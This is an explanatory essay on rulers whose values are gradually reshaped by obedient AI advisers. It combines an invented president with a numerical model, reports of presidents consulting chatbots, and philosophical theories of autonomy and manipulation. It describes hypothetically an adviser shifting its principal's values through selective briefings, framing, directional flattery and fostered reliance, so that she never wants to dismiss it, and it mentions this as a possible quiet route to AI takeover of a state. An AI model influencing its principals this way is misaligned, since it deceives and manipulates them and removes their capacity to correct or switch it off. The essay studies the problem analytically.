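# Rulers whose values are reshaped by the AI systems serving them

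## What it means for an AI adviser to change a ruler's values

The reshaping of rulers' values by AI is a problem on the border between political philosophy and AI safety, the study of how to keep AI systems from doing serious harm. It concerns a person with final authority over a state who depends on an AI system to inform her, advise her and carry out her orders. The problem arises when the system obeys every order but its advice gradually changes what she wants, so that her orders no longer reflect the wishes she had when she took office. This differs from the familiar worry that an AI system might disobey, and it raises the question of whether the state is still under human control.

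In this report, a ruler is any person or small group with final authority over a state or a comparable power. This includes elected presidents as well as dictators. The adviser is the AI system that informs, counsels and acts for the ruler. AI researchers use the word principal, borrowed from economics, for the person whose wishes an agent is supposed to serve, so a president is the principal of her AI adviser.

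### Values, beliefs and preferences

A person's values are what she cares about for its own sake and how much she cares about each thing. Her preferences, meaning how she ranks the options in front of her, depend on both her values and her beliefs about facts. Suppose a president vetoes a surveillance bill. She may do so because she cares more about privacy than about catching a few more criminals, or because she thinks the bill would not catch any. In the second case, an adviser could reverse her preference with a good study of police work without changing her values. Much ordinary advice works this way. The distinction is not always clear, though, since a president who comes to believe that her opponents are traitors may end up caring less about their rights.

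A ruler's values also change without AI, as she ages, fights wars, loses friends and listens to courtiers. Value drift is gradual change in a person's values, whatever the cause. To say that an adviser changed a ruler's values is to say that they differ from what they would have been if the adviser had not acted. The no-adviser baseline is the way her values would have developed in that case, which nobody can observe.

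### Intent alignment

In 2018 the AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed a deliberately narrow definition of an aligned AI as one that is trying to do what its operator wants. In a 2021 interview with the podcast AXRP, he used the more specific term "intent alignment" for this property. His usual example of the opposite was a system that wants a world full of paperclips while humanity wants to flourish.

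Christiano's definition of alignment concerns an AI's motive, not its success. He compared an aligned AI to a human assistant trying as hard as he can to do what his employer wants. If the assistant buys apples because he wrongly thinks she wants them, he has made a mistake but is still aligned with her. Learning more about her would make him a better assistant without making him more aligned. Christiano expressly allowed that an aligned AI could also make moral and psychological errors.

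This matters for rulers because the definition takes the principal's wants as given. If an adviser changes what a president wants in March and serves her new wants in April, then in April it is trying to do what she wants. It is less clear whether it was doing so in March. Arguably it was not if it knew she would have objected to the change. But if the change was a side effect that neither of them noticed, the definition does not make the adviser misaligned. Early critics made a version of this point, arguing that an AI sincerely trying to help might come up with moral arguments that are wrong but extremely persuasive.

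### An invented president

A hypothetical president must constantly trade civil liberty against security. On her first day, she gives liberty a weight of 70 out of 100 and security the other 30. Her AI adviser obeys every order she gives, but it leans towards a weight of 40 on liberty. Each month, its influence moves her weight on liberty 2% of the remaining distance towards 40.

The distance starts at 30 points. After one month 98% of it remains, after two months 98% of that, and so on, so that the weight she puts on liberty after *n* months is

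40 + 30 × 0.98^*n*

| Time in office | Weight on liberty |
|---|---|
| First day | 70.0 |
| 1 month | 69.4 |
| 1 year | 63.5 |
| 2 years | 58.5 |
| 4 years | 51.4 |
| 8 years | 44.3 |

The ruler's values shift most in the first month, by six tenths of a point. By the end of her eighth year, they shift by less than a tenth of a point a month. She approves of every shift. When she looks back over the past month, she finds that she has become slightly more realistic about security, and she is glad of it. Approving, on reflection, of the values one now holds is called endorsement.

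Small steps in her values can change policy abruptly. If parliament sends her the same surveillance bill every year, and she correctly judges that it reduces liberty exactly as much as it increases security, she vetoes it throughout her first term. In her fifty-fifth month in office, her weight on liberty falls below 50, and she signs the bill from then on, though her beliefs about it have not changed. She would also have signed it in her first week, with her weight on liberty still at 70, if she had learned then that it reduced liberty only a third as much as she had supposed. The signature in the archives would not show whether her beliefs or her values had changed. The adviser would have drafted the veto messages and the later signing statement equally faithfully.

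The numbers are made up. Nobody has measured a monthly rate for a head of state, and the example assumes that she would have stayed at 70 without the adviser, that its pull never weakens, and that no spouse, rival or newspaper influences her in the other direction. The example also doesn't specify where the adviser's lean comes from. A developer might have put it there on purpose, the system might have some aim of its own, or the lean might be an unintended result of training. The last possibility requires no unusual assumptions, and an adviser with such a lean might never refuse an order. CSIS's *AI Biases in Critical Foreign Policy Decisions*, a benchmarking study from a Washington think tank, found that language models show biases on foreign policy decisions, although it also held that careful instruction and further training could reduce them.

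### How the influence could travel

An adviser can change her values in at least five ways. It can give her reasons to care more about security, which she considers and accepts. It can choose what she sees, for example by including a foiled bombing in her morning briefing and leaving out a man the police held for a year by mistake. It can frame her options, for example by offering three versions of a surveillance law but not the option of passing none. It can praise her a little more warmly on the days when she is firm, which would be a form of the sycophancy (telling people what they would like to hear) that researchers have studied in chatbots, but one that pushes her in a particular direction. And she can get into the habit of using it, so that she follows its recommendation in a growing share of her decisions (this share is called her reliance) and comes to think in its terms.

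People who watch governments and companies adopt AI have already commented on some of these channels. AlgorithmWatch's *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government’s Decisions?* points out that when an official asks a chatbot to summarise a complex policy area, the output reflects choices about what to include, omit and present as the consensus. On framing, the World Economic Forum's *How AI is rewriting the decisions that leaders need to make* (2026) argues that AI now affects the thinking that comes before a decision, including which possibilities leaders see. On habit, Constantin (2026), in *Wharton researchers coined 'cognitive surrender'*, described an experiment in which people accepted wrong answers from an AI 80% of the time. Walther (2026), in *When AI Makes Unacceptable Decisions Feel Normal*, warned that the more people use AI, the more it can shape their judgment.

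The 80% figure concerns beliefs, because it comes from questions with right or wrong answers. A person can accept a chatbot's factual claims without changing what they care about. AlgorithmWatch concedes that its most extreme example of influence on actual governments is unprovable.

### What leaders are known to have done

Two presidents drew attention to the subject in the autumn of 2026. *What Trump Has Built* (Cortellessa, 2026), a profile in Time magazine, reports that Donald Trump spent hours in a private Oval Office meeting with Elon Musk in December 2025 asking Grok, Musk's AI chatbot, about his presidency and legacy. According to a passage from the profile reproduced in *How Trump Uses AI Chatbots* (Goddard, 2026), he also asked how Venezuelans would react if the United States captured their president, Nicolás Maduro. An official who was present recalled that Grok described Maduro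 as a widely disliked and repressive ruler, and predicted that much of the population would be glad to see him go. The following month Trump ordered the mission to seize Maduro, and people celebrated in the streets. Officials said Trump came away thinking Grok was ingenious.

No evidence has emerged that Grok determined the military operation, according to The Korea Times' *Does White House ask AI to decide policy?* (2026), an article about two Democratic congressmen who want the White House to preserve its chatbot records. Trump was already ordering missile strikes on Venezuelan boats when he asked Grok a factual question about how a population would behave. If the officials are right, the exchange changed Trump's opinion of Grok, which might affect how far he relies on it later but has no bearing on what he wanted in Venezuela. The questions about his legacy come closer to what he cares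 about, but the passage doesn't give the answers. Trump has also declined to explain how he uses AI. When reporters aboard Air Force One asked him in September 2026, he replied, "Well, I don't want to tell you that," according to Han's *Lee showed how he uses AI. Trump isn't telling* (2026).

On October 21, 2026, South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung, published answers from Google's chatbot in a post on X headed "I asked Gemini". They concerned his decision to have the heads of two investigative bodies, the new Serious Crimes Investigation Agency and the Prosecution Service, attend cabinet meetings. The opposition objected that these bodies might one day have to investigate the president or his party. According to *Why Gemini is at the center of Korean politics* (Yi, 2026), the chatbot's answer was that the objection contradicted the law placing both agencies under the president's authority.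 *국정현안 ‘AI답변’ 근거 삼은 李대통령… 적절성 지적* (이, 2026), a report in the Korean daily Segye Ilbo, adds that the answer called the critics' position "sophistry".

Opposition politicians then asked Gemini themselves and got the answers they wanted. One told a parliamentary audit that the chatbot had described regular attendance by the agency's chief as inappropriate. Another, Na Kyung-won, posted a warning from Gemini about threats to investigative neutrality and accused Lee of getting "a biased answer through a biased question." She may well be right, but the wording may not be the whole explanation, since Han cites two researchers who observed that chatbots can respond differently even to identical questions. Lee said that he had cited Gemini to show that the criticism defied basic logic, not because he lacked the answer, and his spokesman said that he "only checked facts on laws with the AI." Lee had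 been calling for the agency chiefs to attend since January, nine months before his October post, so Gemini is very unlikely to have given him the idea.

The Korean episode does illustrate a danger that the political scientist Keren Yarhi-Milo described in Time two weeks later, in *What Happens When AI Is the President's Advisor?* (2026). She fears that AI will strengthen a leader's existing biases by returning the leader's assumptions "with the authority of objective analysis." The invented president faces a different danger, because her adviser pulls her away from where she started. The kind of adviser that worries Yarhi-Milo would tell her that her starting position of 70 was right. She might then harden to 80, or she might stay at 70 through events that would otherwise have changed her mind. Staying at 70 would also be a departure from the no-adviser baseline, but no record of her opinions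 would show it.

In the week of Lee's post, a Korean journalist asked Joanna Bryson, a researcher on AI and its governance, how anyone can tell whether a president who uses an AI assistant remains meaningfully in control or is just endorsing a machine's conclusion. Bryson (2026), in *Can a president consult an AI oracle?*, offered no test. "There's no simple way to surveil for good use," she wrote. She thinks this is true however powerful the person is, and that the weightier the decisions, the more important it is to surround that person with a network that holds power to account. Her answer relies on the institutions around the president rather than on knowing what the president is thinking. That is sensible if the fear is that a president will approve a bad conclusion in a hurry, because courts and legislatures can catch that. It is less clear what they would catch in the invented case,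 where every order is lawful and the president means each one.

The reports show that heads of state consult chatbots, that one was reportedly impressed, and that another used the output to support his own arguments. They don't show that any leader's values changed, because they don't measure what either man cared about before and after using a chatbot.

Who governs in the invented president's eighth year is therefore a question of principle as much as of evidence, and people disagree about the answer. Some think she still governs, because she makes the decisions and stands by the values she now has. Others think the AI governs, because the values she acts on came from it. A third group holds that she and the adviser share control, or that by this stage nobody in particular has it. Some writers on AI risk see such cases as a way for an AI to take over a state without a fight, by persuading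 the people who already run it. Others doubt that the story would get past its first year, because people who reach high office have values that are hard to change.

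## The view that a ruler who decides and endorses still governs

In the invented president's eighth year, the surveillance bill still becomes law only when she signs it. If she told the adviser to draft a veto message instead, it would, and if she told her staff to switch the adviser off, they would. People who think she still governs can point to these facts, which set her apart from a figurehead. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Personal Autonomy* (2002), a survey of theories about what it takes to govern oneself, mentions an army that dictates which legislation a president must approve. The soldiers and that president are separate decision-makers, and they could force him if he refused, whereas nobody could force the invented president.

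Having the last word gives the president freedom of action, but that may not be enough. Christman (1988), in *Constructing the Inner Citadel*, points out that a person acting on a preference that came from hypnosis faces no restraint. She lacks autonomy because of how she came to have that preference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* describes autonomy as a matter of whether the desires that move a person are independent and authentic. So anyone who relies on the president's last word also needs a reason to think that the wishes behind it are her own.

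### Every ruler's values came from somewhere

The Roman emperor Marcus Aurelius began his *Meditations* by listing the people who had formed him. He thanked his mother, his grandfather and his tutors, including one who had lent him a copy of the philosopher Epictetus. Nobody doubts that Marcus himself governed Rome, even though others had shaped his values. All rulers get their values from parents, teachers, ministers and books, so if having values that came from others meant a ruler did not govern, no ruler would ever have governed.

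The American philosopher Harry Frankfurt drew a stronger conclusion in *Taking Ourselves Seriously; Getting It Right* (2005). He argued that a person becomes responsible for his character by identifying with some of his attitudes, "whether or not it was he that caused himself to have them." In his view, responsibility depends on how a person manages himself now, regardless of how he came to have his character. Frankfurt rejected Aristotle's view that people are responsible for their characters because they partly cause them through the habits they choose to form.

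The example of Marcus shows only that a value can come from outside and still belong to the person who holds it. It doesn't show whether some outside influences are worse than others. Marcus could argue with his tutors and read their rivals in a way that a man hypnotised into admiring Epictetus could not. Philosophers who think it matters how a person acquired a value can accept that Marcus's values were his own and still object to the hypnotist.

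### Who would say what she really wants

Suppose that in the president's sixth year a court finds that the adviser has changed her values and orders her to give liberty a weight of 70 again, as she did on her first day. The judges would have to explain why the first day counts. She had already spent decades among party colleagues, donors and relatives, and at 25 she might have given liberty a weight of 35. By choosing a date, the judges would decide which version of her is the real one, and she would have to govern by their choice.

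The philosopher Isaiah Berlin feared this kind of reasoning because it lets the powerful coerce people in the name of what those people "truly" want. Christman recounts that Berlin scoffed at the idea of an inner structure representing the true self, though he admitted that self-government has some value. The president's earlier self has no obvious authority over her either. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a person can govern herself while abandoning her plans and rejecting her long-term values. Voters who chose her for her record on privacy may feel cheated, but voters also feel cheated when a president changes his mind without help, and they don't usually say that he has stopped governing.

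This is a good argument against letting a court rewrite her values, but a weaker one for the claim that she governs. A doctor may conclude that a cult leader controls a patient without gaining any right to choose the patient's religion. Similarly, the president could have stopped governing even if nobody has the right to overrule her on that ground.

### Frankfurt's test

The view needs an account of what makes a desire a person's own, and Frankfurt had supplied one long before his lectures, in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971). He distinguished first-order desires, which are desires to do something, such as sign a bill, from second-order desires, which are desires to have a certain desire. His example of a second-order desire is a doctor who treats drug addicts and wants to feel their craving so that he can understand it, but has no wish to take the drug. A person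 who wants a particular desire to be the one that moves him to act has what Frankfurt called a second-order volition. He used the term "wantons" for creatures that have no second-order volitions, such as animals and small children.

Frankfurt illustrated the theory with three drug addicts who have the same irresistible craving. The first hates the craving and fights it, but always loses. When he takes the drug, he acts against his will, because he wanted a different desire to move him. The second is a wanton, who never considers which of his desires should move him. The third is delighted to be an addict and would try to renew his craving if it began to fade. Frankfurt thought that this willing addict takes the drug of his own free will, because he is moved by the desire that he wants to be moved by.

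The president vetoes the surveillance bill out of concern for privacy and later signs it out of concern for security. Each time, the concern that moves her is the one she wants to be moved by at the time. She would pass Frankfurt's test if she applied it at the end of any month in her eight years in office.

She passes so reliably because each test compares her desires in a given month with her attitude to them that month. The standard therefore changes as she does. The woman who took office might be appalled by the president of the eighth year, but her earlier opinion is not part of the test. The test is also undemanding. In his later lectures, Frankfurt wrote that people identify with most of what they find in their own minds without noticing, and sometimes in weary resignation.

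The test detects cruder kinds of influence. Frankfurt imagined a man with a sudden urge to kill the son he loves. The man recoils from the urge, and it gives him no reason to act. If an adviser gave the president an urge to jail journalists and she was ashamed of it, she too would be rejecting her own urge, and so would fail the test. But the test would not detect the influence of an adviser that changed both what she wanted and what she wanted to want.

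Frankfurt says the willing addict takes the drug of his own free will, but his will is not free, because the craving would move him whether he liked it or not. The story of the president doesn't settle whether she is in the same position. She may be able to resist the pull towards 40 and simply not want to. If she can't resist it, she signs the bill of her own free will without having a free will. Frankfurt considered that enough for moral responsibility, but someone asking whether a human being controls the state might reasonably want more.

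In a footnote, he added that someone else might have deliberately caused the willing addict's addiction. Both could then be fully responsible for the drug-taking, just as two people who flick separate switches at the same moment can each be fully responsible for turning on a light. By the same reasoning, the president and a developer who deliberately built the lean into her adviser could both be fully responsible for the surveillance law.

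### Dworkin's test

Gerald Dworkin, another American philosopher, built on Frankfurt's work. In *The Concept of Autonomy* (1981), he held that a person is autonomous only when he identifies with the influences that motivate him. In a 1988 book, he instead emphasized the ability to reflect critically on one's desires and to accept or change them as a result. He reasoned that a brainwasher damages a person's ability to accept or reject her desires, which is worse than interfering with any single act of acceptance.

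The president seems to have this ability. As far as anyone can tell, she could disapprove of any month's change, and she could order the adviser to write the case for privacy if she wanted to hear it. But she has approved 96 times in a row. A president with sound judgement who kept agreeing would have the same record as one who had lost the ability to disagree. It would help to know of a month in which she looked back, disliked a change and reversed it, but the story doesn't include one.

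### The regress

Both tests rely on the president's approval, which the adviser may also have produced. One could check that approval by asking whether she approves of it in turn, that is, whether she wants to be the kind of person who is glad to have become more realistic about security. She probably does, but the adviser may have influenced this attitude too, and the same problem arises with every further check. Christman traces the objection to Irving Thalberg, who raised it against Dworkin in 1978.

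Christman illustrates the problem with a woman raised to see life as a subservient housewife as her true calling. She wants to serve her family and approves of wanting it, so she passes Frankfurt's test, although her values seem to be the product of her conditioning. In a harder version from Marilyn Friedman, whose work Christman also discusses, the woman hates washing the dishes but makes herself do it on principle. A theory that identifies her with her principles would count the hatred as foreign to her, though it may be the one attitude her upbringing did not shape. Similarly, the president might feel uneasy as she signs a detention order and put it down to squeamishness, when the unease is a remnant of the values she brought to office.

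Watson (1975), in *Free Agency*, raised a different difficulty. He argued that a second-order desire is still only a desire, so adding one to a conflict just adds another competing desire, and the person might not care whether it wins. Watson looked instead at what a person judges worth doing. Her values, on his account, are the principles and aims she would set out, when calm and not deceiving herself, as making up a good and defensible life. She acts freely when those judgements govern what she does.

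Watson's account may explain better than Frankfurt's why some desires count as a person's own, but it doesn't help with the adviser, because in a cool moment the president would defend her concern for security sincerely and at length. Watson recognised that alcohol or a strong desire can distort a person's judgement for a while, and that the person is likely to regret it afterwards. But the adviser's influence lasts for eight years, so the president never has a time free of it in which she might regret its effects.

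### Wholehearted identification

Frankfurt anticipated the regress. He wrote in 1971 that a person can end it by committing herself decisively to a desire, because the commitment "resounds" through all the higher levels and leaves no further question to ask. Watson thought this arbitrary because it seemed to be a refusal to go on. In 1987 Frankfurt explained that a decisive commitment requires the person to have no reservations and to believe that no further accurate inquiry would require her to change her mind. He called this wholehearted identification.

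Frankfurt compared it to checking a sum, an analogy discussed in lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare. After adding up a column of figures several times, a person stops because she expects every accurate review to give the same answer, so her stopping isn't arbitrary. Frankfurt later spoke of being satisfied with one's motives, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Personal Autonomy* explain as an absence of "restlessness or resistance".

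This is a fair answer to part of the objection, because every ruler has to stop reflecting somewhere and leave a last attitude unchecked. But the comparison with arithmetic fits the president less well. Someone who adds a column five times on the same faulty calculator will get the same wrong answer each time and confidently expect it on the sixth. Similarly, the president would review her values using briefings that the adviser writes. She could meet Frankfurt's condition without ever having made an accurate inquiry, because the condition concerns what she believes such an inquiry would show.

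Christman raised the case of a hypnotist who gives a person a desire and instructs her to keep identifying with it even after she learns about the hypnosis. Her commitment would be fully decisive, so one must either call her autonomous or admit that decisive commitment is not enough for autonomy. Given his remarks about origins, Frankfurt must say that the desire is hers. That position is consistent, and it gives the president the strongest possible claim to govern, because no discovery about the adviser could weaken it. Many people will find the position hard to accept for the same reason.

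### Procedural independence

Dworkin did not go so far. His "full formula" for autonomy, which Christman quotes, has a second condition, which requires that nothing has influenced the person's identification in a way that makes the process "in some way alien to the individual." He called this condition procedural independence. In the epilogue to his 1988 book, *The Theory and Practice of Autonomy*, he distinguished roughly between influences that interfere with the rationality of a person's reflection, such as hypnotic suggestion and deception, and those that don't, such as true information and rational inquiry. He observed that when a hypnotist is at work, we think of someone else as responsible for the person's reasoning and conclusions.

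On Dworkin's account, the president may fail to be autonomous even though she decides and endorses her values, because of how the adviser led her to them. *Disputing Autonomy* (Anderson, 2008) treats Frankfurt and Dworkin as representing two responses to the regress, the first based on the structure of a person's attitudes and the second on the procedure behind them. A follower of Frankfurt doesn't need to know anything about the adviser to say that she governs, but a follower of Dworkin would need to examine the briefings.

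The briefings might not settle whether she meets the condition. She does if the adviser persuaded her with honest arguments, and she does not if it invented a bombing. The case is less clear if it reported a real foiled bombing but left out the man held by mistake, because everything she read was true and her reasoning about it may have been flawless. Dworkin admitted in the *Epilogue* that the criteria still needed working out, and called this perhaps the most crucial of the conceptual problems he was leaving open. The line between honest advice and manipulation is itself disputed, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that it is very hard to say which kinds of reasoning undermine autonomy without relying on the idea of autonomy itself.

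### The power to dismiss the adviser

Suppose that in the president's sixth year an engineer proves to her that the adviser has leaned towards 40 since she took office. If she had learned this in her first week, she would have switched it off. Now she thanks the engineer and keeps the adviser, because she thinks it understood security before she did. She can still dismiss it, but six years of its advice have removed her wish to do so.

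Her gratitude doesn't prove that anything went wrong, since many people are thankful for a teacher whose influence they would have resisted at first. Frankfurt would add that she has a remedy, because a person who renounces an inclination and struggles conscientiously against it is no longer responsible for its persistence. She could do this tomorrow but doesn't want to, and on his account that reluctance is also her own.

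If a ruler governs because she endorses her values, her power to dismiss the adviser adds nothing to the argument. Frankfurt's willing addict cannot give up his drug, but his desire for it is still his own because he endorses it. On Dworkin's account, the answer depends on whether the adviser has damaged her ability to consider dismissing it, and her power to do so doesn't show whether it has. That power seemed to guarantee her control because she could use it against the adviser. Those who think she still governs have to explain what it guarantees once the adviser's influence has ensured that she will never want to use it.

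## The view that the AI governs when it is the source of the ruler's values

Suppose the invented president had chosen a different adviser on her first day, just as obedient but leaning towards a weight of 90 on liberty instead of 40. Everything else stays the same, including the monthly pull of 2%. Her weight on liberty after *n* months is now 90 − 20 × 0.98^*n*, so she ends her eighth year near 87 instead of near 44. She vetoes the surveillance bill every year, whereas with the original adviser she signs it from her fifty-fifth month. With either adviser, she makes every decision herself and approves of every change in her values.

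People who think the AI governs can build a test on this comparison. The source test holds the ruler fixed, varies the adviser's lean and checks whether policy changes with it. If it does, the adviser is the source of the policy, even though the ruler signs every order. The test can also be reversed by keeping the same adviser and changing the president. The table shows how much weight three presidents who take office with different values give to liberty after eight years.

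| Weight on first day | After 8 years, adviser leaning to 40 | After 8 years, adviser leaning to 90 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 41.4 | 84.2 |
| 70 | 44.3 | 87.1 |
| 90 | 47.2 | 90.0 |

Electing the president who starts at 90 rather than the one who starts at 50 raises the final weight by less than six points, while switching from the adviser that leans to 40 to the one that leans to 90 raises it by about 43. In the eighth year, all three presidents sign the surveillance bill if they have the first adviser and veto it if they have the second. Someone could therefore predict the outcome from the adviser alone. This is the strongest case for saying that control has passed to the AI, because voters choose policies partly by choosing a person, and by this point that choice makes almost no difference.

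The test doesn't show when the adviser starts to govern. The president's weight on liberty is always an average of her first-day value and the adviser's lean, with her first-day value counting for 78% after one year and 14% after eight. Its share falls below half in her thirty-fifth month, but nobody would notice anything unusual that month. The result also depends on the rate of the adviser's pull, which is invented. If it were 0.2% a month, she would veto the bill throughout her time in office with either adviser, ending at 64.8 with one and 73.5 with the other.

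### Whether the adviser is really the source

The philosophers Oisín Deery and Eddy Nahmias have a more exact theory of what makes something the source of an action. *On the manipulator-focused response to manipulation cases* (De Marco and Cyr, 2024) explains that, on this theory, the source is the earlier cause with the strongest link to the action. A link is strong if changing the cause reliably changes the action and the link survives changes in the circumstances. A shot to the heart has a more stable link to a death than a shot to the leg, because a nearby doctor could save someone shot in the leg.

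The adviser's lean meets this standard far better than the president's first-day values do. But her decision in the eighth year is also a very reliable cause of the law, since the bill fails if she vetoes it. De Marco and Cyr report a similar puzzle about a mob boss who orders a hitman to kill someone. The boss's decision is more stably linked to the murder, but the hitman's decision is a better guide to exactly how and when it happens. Neither link is stronger in both respects, so the theory doesn't identify a source. The adviser may be like the boss, because its lean sets the direction of policy over the years while the president decides on each bill. The comparison is awkward, though, because the president, unlike the hitman, gives the orders.

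The source test therefore shows where the president's values came from, but someone can accept that and still think she governs. Only a further argument could show that the origin of her values matters to who governs.

### Ann, Beth and Sally

The American philosopher Alfred Mele supplied such an argument with a story about two academics. Ann is a philosopher who works twelve hours a day, seven days a week, and enjoys nearly all of it. Her colleague Beth is equally talented but values many other things above philosophy, for reasons she has thought about for years. Their dean wants Beth to be more like Ann. Without telling either woman, the dean hires psychologists to find out what drives Ann, and brainwashers to give Beth the same values overnight and remove any competing ones. Beth wakes up devoted to philosophy and, on reflection, approves of her new way of life as fully as Ann approves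 of hers.

Ann and Beth now have the same desires and the same attitudes to those desires. If a theory bases autonomy only on a person's present state of mind, it implies that either both women are autonomous or neither is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares the properties that such theories rely on to an object's weight or shape, which don't depend on how the object came to have them. Mele thinks that Ann is autonomous and that Beth, in her new devotion to philosophy, is not. If he is right, autonomy depends partly on how a person acquired her values. Theories that accept this are called historical. Dworkin's theory is historical because it requires procedural independence, but Frankfurt's is not.

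Mele has a harsher case about responsibility, which De Marco and Cyr quote. Sally goes to bed as one of the kindest people on Earth. While she sleeps, psychologists replace her values with those of Chuck, a murderer. When Chuck was younger, he enjoyed torturing animals, but not wholeheartedly, and he deliberately set out to become wholehearted about it. Sally wakes with a surprising desire to kill her neighbour, finds that it fits her values perfectly, and kills him that afternoon. Many people think Chuck is responsible for the murder he committed but Sally isn't responsible for killing her neighbour. A review of *Manipulated Agents* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews suggests Frankfurt could agree by saying that Sally is not herself that day and doesn't really identify with the desire. The reviewer wasn't sure Frankfurt would accept this, and Frankfurt probably wouldn't, given his view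 that a person's attitudes can be his own whatever caused them.

### Christman's test

A historical theory has to specify which histories are acceptable. John Christman proposed a test in 1991, and Mele (1993), in *History and Personal Autonomy*, quotes its three conditions:

- The person did not resist the development of a desire when she paid attention to it, or would not have resisted if she had paid attention.
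- Her lack of resistance was not due to anything that inhibits self-reflection.
- Her reflection was at least minimally rational and free of self-deception.

Christman's *Defending Historical Autonomy* (1993) extended the test from desires to values and character traits. Roughly, a value is not a person's own if she would reject it on learning how it arose. The test is attractive because it leaves the judgement to her, so no court or philosopher has to decide what she truly wants.

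Beth fails the test if she would be outraged to learn what the dean did. But the new Beth cares about philosophy more than anything else, and may think the dean did her a favour. The president's answer depends on when she learns the truth. In her first week she would have switched the adviser off, but when the engineer showed her its lean in her sixth year, she thanked him and kept the adviser. Christman's second condition would exclude her later answer if six years of the adviser's briefings had inhibited her self-reflection. It isn't obvious that they had, because she may reflect often and carefully, though on material the adviser selected.

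Derk Pereboom, a philosopher who doubts that anyone has the kind of free will needed to deserve blame, raises the same objection to a related theory, which requires people to take ownership of the way they reason. In *Responses to John Martin Fischer and Dana Nelkin*, he argues that a manipulator could cause someone to meet that requirement too.

Christman conceded other difficulties. What a person would have thought if she had reflected could depend on irrelevant accidents, such as her mood that day. And someone might love playing the piano but hate her teacher's methods. Christman later revised his theory. In the revised version, which Quante (2012) examines in *Autonomous by default*, what matters is whether the person would feel alienated from the value itself after reflecting on how she came to have it. This helps with the piano case but not with Beth or the president, who don't feel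 alienated from anything.

Garnett's *Freedom and Indoctrination* has a better answer to the problem of corrupted approval. Garnett understands freedom as not being subject to a foreign will. When one person gets another to do something, the first person's will is not foreign to the second if she could understand what he intends and how he means to achieve it, and would not repudiate it. For example, a smoker who hires a hypnotist to help her quit is not subject to the hypnotist's will. Garnett adds that a failure to repudiate doesn't count if it itself results from subjection to a foreign will.

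If the adviser has a will at all, this addition disqualifies the president's gratitude in her sixth year. Her last opinion free of the adviser's influence was in the first week, when she would have objected. Giving special weight to that week is less troubling here than when the judges did it, because nobody is proposing to restore her to 70. But Garnett also requires his rule to give a definite answer when applied repeatedly. It might not for a ruler who had used AI advisers since childhood, because none of her opinions would be free of their influence.

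### Change overnight and change through conversation

When Sally wakes up, she is astonished by what she wants. The president never experiences anything like that. She is awake throughout, can argue with the adviser, and listens to it over 96 months in which she also meets ministers and reads the news. Critics can fairly say that Ann and Beth are therefore a poor model for the president.

Mele's own explanation of his cases supports the critics. Like some other philosophers, he thinks that what went wrong for Beth and Sally is that the change bypassed their capacity to assess their values critically and decide whether to keep them. If the adviser gave the president honest reasons and she weighed them, it did not bypass that capacity. Her case is more like theirs if the adviser influenced her mainly by leaving things out of her briefings, since she could not assess omissions she didn't know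 about.

The monthly changes are also small, at most six tenths of a point. Mele himself thinks mild manipulation may make no difference to responsibility. He imagines Carl, who has promised to give up snacks for six months. Someone flashes subliminal messages that give Carl an urge to snack about once a day, and he gives in about 5% of the time. Carl could resist every time, so it seems odd to excuse him because the urge came from a manipulator. But Carl still disapproves of snacking at the end of the six months, whereas the president's changes accumulate until she signs a bill she would once have vetoed.

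### Pereboom's four cases

Pereboom denies that the speed of a change matters. He wrote a series of cases about a man called Plum, who kills White for selfish reasons.

1. Neuroscientists press a button just before Plum considers the killing. This makes his reasoning selfish enough that he is certain to decide on it.
2. Neuroscientists program Plum at the start of his life to reason selfishly much of the time, intending that he will one day decide to kill White.
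3. Plum's community trains him to reason this way before he is old enough to prevent it.
4. Plum has an ordinary upbringing, but the past and the laws of nature determine everything that happens, including his decision.

In every case, Plum responds to reasons, does not act on an irresistible desire and has the second-order desires that Frankfurt's test requires. According to Gregg Caruso's *Précis of Derk Pereboom's Free Will, Agency, and Meaning in Life*, Pereboom expects readers to agree that Plum is not responsible in Case 1. He argues that no difference between one case and the next could make Plum responsible, whether the programming happens a few seconds before the killing or forty years before it. He concludes that Plum is not responsible in Case 4 either, and that if the past determines everything people do, nobody deserves blame or praise simply for having done something.

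The president resembles the Plum of Case 3, except that her training began when she was an adult who could have resisted it. If Pereboom is right, the slowness of the adviser's influence doesn't make her responsible for the surveillance law. But his argument does little to support the view that the AI governs, because it applies just as well to a president who has never used an AI. It is also about responsibility, which is different from control. In Case 4, Plum is not responsible even though nobody else controls him.

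Some philosophers reject the argument by starting from the ordinary case. Michael McKenna replies that it isn't clear that Plum lacks responsibility there, so it isn't clear in the manipulation cases either. Pereboom accepts that his argument can't compel anyone whose intuitions differ from his. Those who think the AI governs also need to resist his argument. They have to find a feature that manipulation has and an ordinary upbringing lacks, and show that the adviser's influence has it.

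### The great teacher

A president's love of liberty might come from a schoolteacher who inspired her when she was twelve. With a different teacher, she would have become a different politician and pursued different policies. The source test therefore implies that the teacher rules the country. This is a serious objection to the test, because nobody would call the teacher the ruler, however great her influence.

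The philosopher Gideon Yaffe drew a distinction that may answer it. In an example of his that De Marco and Cyr recount, someone locks a child in a dark room and conditions him never to rebel against a monarch. A second child undergoes the same confinement and conditioning through misfortune. Both might grow up equally docile. But if the first child began to rebel, his captor would act to make him obedient again, whereas the second child would grow up differently. In Yaffe's view, an influence that adjusts to secure a particular result leaves a person with fewer possible lives.

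Garnett reaches a similar conclusion by comparing two imaginary schools. Teachers at Indoctrination High instil fixed doctrines that their pupils will never question, while teachers at Enlightened College want their pupils to believe whatever is true and train them to criticise what they learn. He holds that a person is more subject to a foreign will the more it raises the likelihood of the intended result, and the more specific that result is. The teachers at Enlightened College can't predict what their pupils will conclude, so they control them very little. A teacher would have more control if she cared only that a pupil voted for one particular law, and kept calling him until he did.

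It isn't clear which kind of influence the president's adviser has. Suppose that after four years, when her weight on liberty is 51.4, a scandal about wrongful arrests raises it to 65. The adviser's pull increases from about 0.2 points a month to 0.5, because it is always 2% of the remaining distance, and 39 months later she is back at 51.4. Her return doesn't show that the adviser is correcting her as the captor corrects the child, because a marble pushed up the side of a bowl also rolls back to the bottom with nobody steering it. An adviser that wrote the same briefings whatever she thought could have this effect. One that responded to the scandal by adding more foiled bombings to her briefings, or by becoming more flattering, would be adjusting its methods to bring her back.

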